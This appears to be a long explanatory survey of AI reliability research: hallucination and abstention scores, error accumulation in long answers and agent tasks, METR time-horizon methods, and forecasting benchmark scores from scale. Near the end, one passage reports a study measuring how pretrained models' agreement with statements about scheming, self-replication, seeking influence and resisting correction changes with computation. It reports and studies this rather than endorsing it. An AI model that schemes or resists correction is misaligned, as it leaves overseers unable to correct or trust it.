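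Knowledge depends strongly on scale, while abstention seems to depend more on what the developer trains for. Among models with public weights, Artificial Analysis found a strong relationship between accuracy on this test and model size. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis attributed the Claude models' lead to their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models did well mainly because they knew more. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis was reporting that Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy so far but hallucinated more than its predecessor. Google's hallucination rate fell from 88 percent to 4 percent in two model generations, far too large a drop for the new set of questions to explain.

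A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it hardly answers anything, so the rate is only informative when reported with accuracy. In September, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent.

The best choice among the leading models depends on how harmful an error is. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12 = 67. With a penalty of 9, it scores 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than never answering. A model with 60 percent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4 percent would score about 58 with the lower penalty and 46 with the higher one.

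Artificial Analysis's general index can lower a model's score when the model answers one more question correctly. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5 percent. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and leaves 9 unanswered. If it then answers one of those 9 correctly, its accuracy rises by 1 point, but its hallucination rate rises from 57 to 60 percent, because the same 12 errors are now divided by the 20 questions it didn't get right instead of 21. The combined contribution of the two measures to the index falls slightly. A penalty on the total number of wrong answers would avoid this.

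### Do errors snowball in long answers?

When a model writes several paragraphs, an early mistake can affect everything after it, which tests with short questions don't show. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied longer answers from 11 models in the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters and without extended reasoning. The models wrote biographies, answers to open-ended factual prompts, and descriptions of things that people had asked chatbots about. Claude split the answers into individual claims and checked them against web searches or, for the descriptions, a fixed collection of web pages.

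Chakrabarti then estimated how likely a claim was to lack support at the start and at the end of an answer. The headline result is that larger models start with up to 7 times fewer unsupported claims, while the "degradation" within an answer grows by up to 39 times. Degradation here means the relative rise from start to end:

$$\text{degradation}=\frac{h_{\text{end}}-h_{\text{start}}}{h_{\text{start}}}$$

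where $h$ is the rate of unsupported claims. Multiplying out the published figures for the biographies gives the rate at the end.

| Qwen3 parameters | Unsupported at start (%) | Degradation (%) | Unsupported at end (%) | Supported overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0 | 1.6 | 99 | 8.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 90.1 | 5.8 | 95 | 13.4 |
| 4 billion | 66.5 | 38.7 | 92 | 28.1 |
| 8 billion | 42.4 | 63.2 | 69 | 47.5 |
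| 14 billion | 15.8 | 127.2 | 36 | 67.2 |
| 32 billion | 13.8 | 229.6 | 45 | 65.1 |

The largest model is far more accurate than the smallest at both the start and the end of an answer, so it is misleading to say that bigger models are less reliable. The 14-billion-parameter model does slightly better than the largest overall, but the estimates of how much these two models degrade are very uncertain.

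Most of the 39-fold increase comes from dividing by a shrinking starting rate of unsupported claims. A model that starts at 97 percent can get at most 3 percent worse in relative terms, because the rate can't exceed 100 percent. Only a model that starts out fairly accurate can degrade by 230 percent. A straight-line fit in the same paper gives an increase of about 13-fold instead of 39-fold. In that fit, the rate rises over the course of an answer by 24 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 22 points for the largest.

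Odds are a fairer basis for comparison because they have no such ceiling. Over the course of a biography, the odds that a claim is unsupported rise 2.3-fold for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5.2-fold for the largest. The larger model's rise is still steeper, but by a much smaller margin. Among the Llama models writing biographies, however, the smallest has the steepest rise. On the open-ended prompts, the rise is steeper for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families.

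A reader who checks the first few claims of a long answer and finds them correct may trust the rest too much. In the study, the largest Qwen3 model's estimated rate of unsupported claims rises from about one in seven early in a long answer to almost one in two later.

It is less clear that early errors cause the later ones. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made an unsupported claim 29 percent of the time after a supported one and 50 percent of the time after an unsupported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 74 and 80 percent. But obscure details tend to appear together, and a biography usually begins with what its subject is best known for, so later claims may simply be harder to get right.

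Chakrabarti also tried to reduce errors by comparing the word probabilities of the model writing the answer with those of a larger model from the same family. Where the two diverged strongly, the experiment made candidate words with unusual levels of disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent across six models. Many later errors are therefore avoidable, but the method may work partly by passing on the larger model's knowledge. It also requires running a better model at every step, so it isn't yet a practical fix.

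### What consistency checks, training and search can change

A simpler check uses only the model itself. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The error rates below follow from the published accuracy and net scores.

| Model | Correct, before → after (%) | Wrong, before → after (%) |
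|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The check removed between a third and about two-thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

Telling the models about the penalty helped too. With a stated penalty of 1, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 without the consistency check, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 18. But the models were still not cautious enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four had negative scores without the check and would have done better by never answering.

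Consistency checks may be less effective in long answers. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, which is how much the meanings of several sampled continuations differ. It was 28 to 34 percent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in a run. Once a model has written a false premise, its continuations may all build on that premise, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence that a claim is true.

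Changes in training can also reduce hallucination. In some of their simulations, Miao and Kearns halved it by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6 percent of the data. This deliberately made the models less calibrated, and the theorem leaves open the possibility that less calibrated models hallucinate less. The experiments used a simplified setting, so the same fraction may not be enough for a commercial model. Google's fall from 88 to 4 percent is better evidence that large reductions are possible in practice, although it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

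Search tools address a different part of the problem by supplying facts that the model never learned. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the gap between a model's best possible reliability and perfection into two parts:

$$1-R^*=\delta_r+\delta_u$$

$R^*$ is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. The gap has two parts: $\delta_r$ comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, and $\delta_u$ comes from matters of taste with no fixed answer. For factual questions $\delta_u$ is zero, so retrieving enough information could in principle close the whole gap. Majumdar's result describes the best any model could do. It doesn't measure how many errors remain when a real model searches, misreads a page or chooses a bad source.

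Search helps only if the model uses it and the answer is available. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title, and none searched the web. A library catalogue could probably have settled the question. But if nobody has published a person's birthday, a model with search still has to detect and report that it found nothing.

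## What do small error rates do to long tasks?

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right will fail most tasks that need 200 correct steps in a row. The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one question (pass^k), but in a long task a single mistake can ruin all the earlier work. Real agents do better or worse than this arithmetic predicts, depending on whether they repair their mistakes and how many steps have to be right.

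### The step-success formula

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any error is fatal. The chance of getting through $H$ steps is then $p^H$. Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which overall success falls to $s$:

$$p^{H}=s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
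|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When per-step accuracy $p$ is close to 1, a model has a 50 percent chance of finishing a task of about $0.693/(1-p)$ steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. A short test can easily miss such a gain. On 100 one-step questions, a model with 99 percent accuracy has a 37 percent chance of a perfect score, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy has a 90 percent chance. If both get everything right, their scores are the same, although the more accurate model can finish tasks ten times as long.

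Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slowing progress on short tests can be misleading. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the horizon, and raising it from 99.5 to 99.75 doubles it again, even though the second gain is half as large.

### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they already have the plan and all the knowledge they need. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 88 after "alarm" and 57 after "coach".

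The main experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

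Larger models lasted considerably longer, even though the task required no extra knowledge. Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add pairs of numbers, did so almost perfectly for long stretches. The difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The drop could have come from the growing length of the input or from the models seeing their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and then measured accuracy at turn 100.

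When the history contained no errors, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so scale had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns. But even these models made more mistakes as the number of errors in the history increased, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Unsupported claims also cluster in long factual answers, but this experiment is much better evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A likely reason for self-conditioning is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, including its mistakes.

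Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them care less about matching the context, or it may have helped that the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Other fixes were less successful:

- Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps were still affected by earlier errors.
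- Telling models to recheck their totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for input. It hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
- Removing older turns helped a lot, but a running sum needs only the latest total. A coding agent may still need a requirement from the first message.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. Without it, even the largest models could not add more than six numbers with 80 percent accuracy when they received many words at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900, so both would look perfect on most short tests.

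These models all date from 2025, and a few lines of code could do the sums without error, so the study is more useful for explaining how long tasks fail than for showing what current agents can do. There is some evidence of the same problem in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in 20 percent of cases on GAIA (general research tasks), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). These are rough estimates, since it is often debatable which step was wrong.

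### Repaired errors and steps that don't matter

The formula counts every error as fatal, but a programmer who mistypes a command usually just types it again. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the 50 percent horizon becomes approximately

$$H_{0.5}\approx\frac{0.693}{(1-p)(1-r)}$$

An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors can handle tasks about as long as one that errs on 0.1 percent of steps and repairs none. This comparison ignores the extra steps that repairs take.

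Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating a failed action. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information themselves. That makes sense, because an agent can't fix an error it hasn't noticed. A false assumption in a market report, unlike a bug that fails a software test, may never produce an error message.

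Tasks also differ in how many steps have to be right. If a task has 1,000 steps but only 50 are critical, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step and no ability to repair errors succeeds 61 percent of the time. If all 1,000 are critical, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Errors also aren't spread evenly over steps. GPT-6.2 Astra fails few easy questions, and nearly all of those it fails, it fails consistently. An agent like that could finish very long tasks if they didn't include the kinds of steps it gets wrong.

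### How METR measures the length of a task

Real jobs don't divide neatly into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their length by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, working as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It also has AI agents attempt each task six times and fits a curve to each agent's results:

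$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50 and 80 percent time horizons are the values of $t$ at which $P(t)$ equals 50 and 80 percent. They are $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ and $2^{(\alpha-\ln 4)/\beta}$, so a flatter curve puts them further apart.

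A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because the parts of a task have to be connected.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
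| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That row's interval is so wide partly because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks. Long tasks are also the hardest to time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

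Newer models are too capable for these tasks to measure reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, although the model still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

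The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50 percent horizons. METR's original figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The two horizons had almost the same doubling time, 207 days at 50 percent and 204 at 80, so the ratio between them stayed roughly constant as models improved. If both now double every 131 days, the 80 percent horizon will take about 11 months to reach today's 50 percent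 horizon.

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

### Is the failure rate constant?

If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, its success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that this simple model might explain METR's early data. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 70 percent of one-hour tasks would succeed on 49 percent of two-hour tasks. Ord thought that if the model fit well, that would also suggest that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

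A constant rate makes the 80 percent horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50 percent one, whatever the agent's ability, because $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8 \approx 3.1$. The observed gap is larger. Later analyses therefore used a Weibull curve,

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/c)^{\kappa}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$ and $c$ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa=1$, falls over time if $\kappa$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

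The choice of curve matters most when a user needs high reliability. These GPT-5 horizons come from curves that all match the model's original 50 percent figure. The last two curves also match its 80 percent figure.

| Curve | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Weibull, $\kappa=0.67$ | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 14 seconds |

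Nobody measured the 99 percent values, and they differ more than eightfold. The 25-minute figure comes from METR's fitted curve, so it partly depends on the shape METR assumed.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that METR's data compare different tasks, and that differences between tasks can produce a falling curve like this. The curve therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 8 hours. Average success is 58 percent at one hour, so a constant failure rate would predict 34 percent at two hours. The actual average is 45 percent, because most of the successes at two hours come from the easier group. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

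METR's results suggest that such differences are large. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run independently had a 50 percent chance of success, only about 3 percent of tasks would give the same result in all six runs. Much of the apparent decline in the failure rate is therefore probably due to differences between tasks.

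The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that succeeded on 90 percent of three-minute tasks would instead succeed on only 35 percent of thirty-minute ones. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is also much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

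A better test is to make the same kind of task longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs and compared three shapes of decline. A constant failure rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, accuracy fell at a threshold, and strong models stayed almost perfect up to that point. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. These results are the best support for a constant rate, but the comparison didn't include a gradually falling rate, which the Weibull fits suggest. In Sinha and colleagues' tests with running sums, the failure rate rose for models without reasoning. It seems unlikely that one pattern holds for all agents and tasks.

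### Horizons in everyday work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its agents did worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the difference is enormous in practice. Using data OpenAI and Google released on their own AI use, Naam calculates that METR-style 80 percent horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In Naam's comparison with the strongest models, the internal horizons are only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

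The METR-style figures are extrapolations from a general capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Critics have also said that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would shorten the 80 percent horizon much more than the 50 percent horizon. If 15 percent of tasks fail at any length and the rest have a constant failure rate, the 80 percent horizon is about one-ninth as long as the 50 percent horizon, instead of about one-third. If more than 20 percent fail at any length, an agent never reaches 80 percent, however short the tasks are.

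## How well can test scores be forecast from smaller models?

Developers can forecast a large model's loss quite accurately from smaller models of the same design. Test scores are harder to forecast, especially for an ability that the small models don't have yet. Forecasts from one model generation to the next are the least reliable, because developers change their training methods between generations.

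### From computation to loss, and from loss to accuracy

The usual method has two steps. Researchers train a series of small models, measure each one's loss on the correct answers to a test, and extend the power law to estimate the loss of a larger model. They then convert that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$A(L)=g+\frac{1-g}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $g$ is the score from guessing, $L_0$ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

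Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, applied both steps to MMLU, the general knowledge test. They fitted the S-curve only to models they trained themselves, including one with 8 billion parameters, and then checked it on OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Accuracy followed loss closely in those models too, although other developers had trained them on different data.

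The shape of the curve makes some abilities much easier to forecast than others. The invented figures below describe two four-option tests whose curves are equally steep ($k=8$). The midpoint is at a loss of 1.0 bits for Test A and 0.6 bits for Test B.

| Loss (bits) | Accuracy on Test A (%) | Accuracy on Test B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 1.6 | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| 1.2 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
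| 1.0 | 62.5 | 27.9 |
| 0.8 | 87.4 | 37.6 |
| 0.4 | 99.4 | 87.4 |

Suppose a developer's small models have losses between 1.6 and 2.0 bits, and the planned large model should reach 1.0. The small models score between 25.0 and 25.6 percent on both tests. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near chance is about 1.4 points, so the developer can't distinguish the two tests from these scores. The large model will score 62.5 percent on Test A and 27.9 percent on the other, and even a perfect forecast of its loss wouldn't help the developer predict this difference. If the small models had losses between 0.8 and 1.2, their scores on Test A would cover the steep part of the curve, and the developer could fit it well.

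Capabilities that improve early are at the other end of the curve, where accuracy is close to 100 percent. A model with a loss of 0.4 scores 99.4 percent on Test A, and an error of 0.05 bits in the loss forecast changes that score by only about 0.3 points, compared with about 7 points in the middle of the curve. But 0.3 points is half of the model's remaining error rate, so the forecast predicts the score much better than it predicts the failure rate. The formula also assumes that accuracy eventually reaches 100 percent, which it won't if the answer key contains mistakes or if scale doesn't fix some failures.

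Scores follow a similar curve when developers use computation for repeated attempts instead of training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that these scores usually form a nearly straight line between about 20 and 80 percent when plotted against the logarithm of computation. Someone who saw only that part of the curve could easily extend the line too far in either direction.

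### The dispute over emergence

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller language models scored at about chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each with the same independent probability of being right, and counts only if all ten are right.

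| Accuracy per token (%) | Whole answer correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 11 |
| 90 | 35 |
| 95 | 60 |
| 99 | 90 |

If an answer counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are correct, steady improvement from 80 to 95 percent accuracy per token raises a model's score on whole answers from 11 to 60 percent. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At 50 percent per token, a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a 100-question test.

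The reply is convincing for many of the published jumps, but it doesn't rule out emergence entirely. Someone who needs a ten-digit account number needs all ten digits, so the ability does become useful over a fairly narrow range of scale. A smoother score helps forecasters predict this only if they know which score to track, and that is much easier to work out after the large model exists.

Some learning is abrupt even on a smooth measure such as loss. When the BERT models that Chen and colleagues trained learned syntax, their loss fell steeply. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that test performance becomes predictable only once pretraining loss falls below a certain threshold. An S-curve with a long flat section would produce roughly this pattern. An ability therefore remains hard to forecast if the smaller models' loss is still above its threshold.

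A sudden jump in a test score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but it can still surprise anyone forecasting from smaller models alone.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

A multiple-choice answer may be only one token long, so the multiplication above can't explain why these tests are hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found a different cause in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters, they calculated how well the score on each question in 12 multiple-choice sets tracked training computation.

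On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability that models gave to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90 percent of the questions. Only about 40 percent had a correlation that high when the measure was the correct option's share of the total probability given to the available options. Accuracy had still lower correlations with computation. The Brier score, a smoother measure that adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, did not restore the relationship.

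Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because a researcher has to predict how the probabilities of specific wrong answers will change, as well as the probability of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 percent and a tempting wrong answer 0.8 percent, with less for the other two. A larger model gives the correct answer 2 percent and the tempting one 3 percent. Its loss on the correct answer is one bit lower than the small model's, but it gets the question wrong.

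The result probably makes forecasting a whole test look harder than it is. Accuracy on one question can only be 0 or 1, so it can't change smoothly with computation, but many of these ups and downs cancel out over hundreds of questions. Some of the models were also small enough to be near chance on the harder tests, where accuracy has little relationship with computation. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends after averaging dozens of tests.

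The format of the questions also affects how well scores can be forecast. Held and colleagues tried three formats on MMLU, which other researchers had cited as an example of unpredictable emergence.

| What the model's probability is for | Variation in loss explained by scale (R²) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The letter of the answer | 0.28 | 82.0 |
| The text of the answer, with no list of options | 0.68 | 57.7 |
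| The letter and the text together | 0.61 | 81.3 |

Answering multiple-choice questions with only a letter gives high accuracy but an erratic loss, since a small model may not have learned to answer this way. Giving both the letter and the text of the answer keeps nearly all the accuracy and most of the predictability. With this format, MMLU performance improved smoothly with scale. Developers can therefore partly control how predictable a test is by choosing the answer format.

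### Which gaps close as models grow?

Even when a forecast of the average is accurate, progress can be slower for some groups of questions or users. To measure this, Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets: CommonPile (openly licensed text), DCLM (filtered web pages) and Nemotron-CC (web pages plus machine-rewritten versions). Training each model took between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). At each compute budget, they varied model size and the amount of data to find the best combination.

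If the error on each kind of text falls as a power law in computation $F$, then so does the ratio of two errors:

$$G(F)=\frac{E_{\text{group}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)}=\gamma F^{\Delta\beta},\qquad \Delta\beta=\beta_{\text{baseline}}-\beta_{\text{group}}$$

$\gamma$ sets the initial gap, and each $\beta$ measures how fast the corresponding error falls. When the group has the higher error, the gap narrows if $\Delta\beta$ is negative and widens if it is positive.

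MMLU tests school and university subjects, and its science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) questions were the baseline. With Nemotron-CC, as computation rose a hundredfold, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. The ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which gives a $\Delta\beta$ of about −0.048.

The gaps in the next table are percentages relative to STEM, at the smallest and largest budgets.

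| Training data | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29 → under 5 | 16 → under 5 | 19 → under 5 |
| DCLM | 21 → 12 | 8 → 2 | 4 → about 0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 21 → 4 | 9 → about 0 | 8 → about 0 |

All the gaps narrowed, so a small model's apparent specialisation in science may only reflect its size. However, the formula can't show whether the gaps will stay closed once they close, because a power law continues past a ratio of 1. With the figures above, the humanities would overtake STEM at about $2\times10^{20}$ FLOPs and then pull further ahead forever, which is hard to believe.

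The researchers used written texts from the International Corpus of English to compare regional varieties with US English. The loss fell for every variety, but at different rates. With each tenfold increase in computation, the gap with US English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percent for Canada, stayed roughly level for Singapore, and widened by 0.3 to 0.8 percent for Nigeria and 0.5 to 0.9 percent for Sri Lanka.

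Models improved faster on varieties of English from countries that had more English speakers online when researchers collected the corpus. Across ten varieties, the correlation was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training data. This suggests that models learn underrepresented varieties more slowly, although with only ten varieties, other differences between the countries could explain the pattern.

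The published figures for Nigeria and Singapore are not fully consistent. The paper reports that, with CommonPile, the two trends crossed at $6\times10^{19}$ FLOPs and were 3 points apart by $10^{20}$. At the published rates, they could have separated by only about 0.2 points over that range. The direction of the trends is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps.

Held and colleagues also varied model size and data separately. Larger models trained on the same amount of data showed the same shifts between varieties. When a model with 40 million parameters was trained on more data, it improved on all the varieties and the gaps between them hardly changed. This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that more data of the same kind does little to help a small model with rare tasks. But here the larger models improved less on some rare varieties than on common ones, possibly because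 extra capacity helps more where there is more text to learn from.

**Statements about AI risk.** The last comparison used 154 sets of questions from Anthropic about behaviours such as seeking influence or resisting correction. A model's score was the average probability it gave to the answer matching the risky behaviour. Agreement with statements about self-improvement, influence and self-replication rose with computation, while agreement with scheming and incorrigibility (resisting human correction) stayed flat or fell. For each tenfold increase in computation, the change ranged from +0.02 to −0.06 percentage points for scheming and from −0.03 to −0.39 for incorrigibility.

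The flat trend is weak reassurance about larger models. The study measured which answers pretrained models assigned high probability, but didn't test how the models act. It also didn't test them after post-training, which can change such behaviour a great deal. And if a model is too small to understand what a question about deceiving its developers implies, a flat trend may be the long flat start of an S-curve.

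All 255 models are tiny by current standards. The study's largest budget, $10^{20}$ FLOPs, is enough to train a model with about 900 million parameters at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, often much less. Because $10^{26}$ is a million times the study's largest budget, applying these slopes to current models could mean extending them over several times the measured range.

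### Forecasts from models that already exist

Training 255 models is expensive, and public models provide many more data points. Ruan and colleagues proposed a method called observational scaling in 2024. Researchers summarise public models' scores on standard tests as a few general abilities, relate these abilities to computation within each model family, and then use an S-curve to predict scores on a harder task. Held and colleagues use part of this approach to check the link between loss and accuracy on other developers' models.

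Prescriptive scaling estimates the score a good developer could reach with a given budget. Researchers fit an S-curve near the top of the published scores, so that badly trained models don't lower it, and check the curve against later releases.

Either method will underestimate scores if developers learn to get more from the same pretraining. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A curve fitted to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have underestimated 3.7 Sonnet's score by about 10 points.

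That index is itself a way to forecast from public results. As Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks. The underlying idea is again an S-curve. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(c_m-d_b)}}$$

where $c_m$ is the model's ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is its steepness. Harder benchmarks take over as easier ones become saturated, so the index can keep rising after any single test has stopped being useful. The price is that a forecast of the index doesn't tell a user whether a model will count chairs correctly.

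Ivanov's comparison of 19 open models also includes an equation that predicts the index from loss and release date. Its R² is 0.90, but Ivanov fitted it to the same 19 models, so that figure doesn't show how well it would predict the index for a new model.

The index's trend can be roughly tested against later models. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 158.6 in March 2026. At the trend of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov quotes from Epoch, the best score in mid-November should have been about 170. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's version of the index, which gives slightly different scores (o3 gets 149 on it and 147.1 on Epoch's). Allowing for that difference, the forecast was perhaps 4 to 6 points too low, or three to five months of progress at the old rate, which is a substantial error for a forecast eight months ahead.

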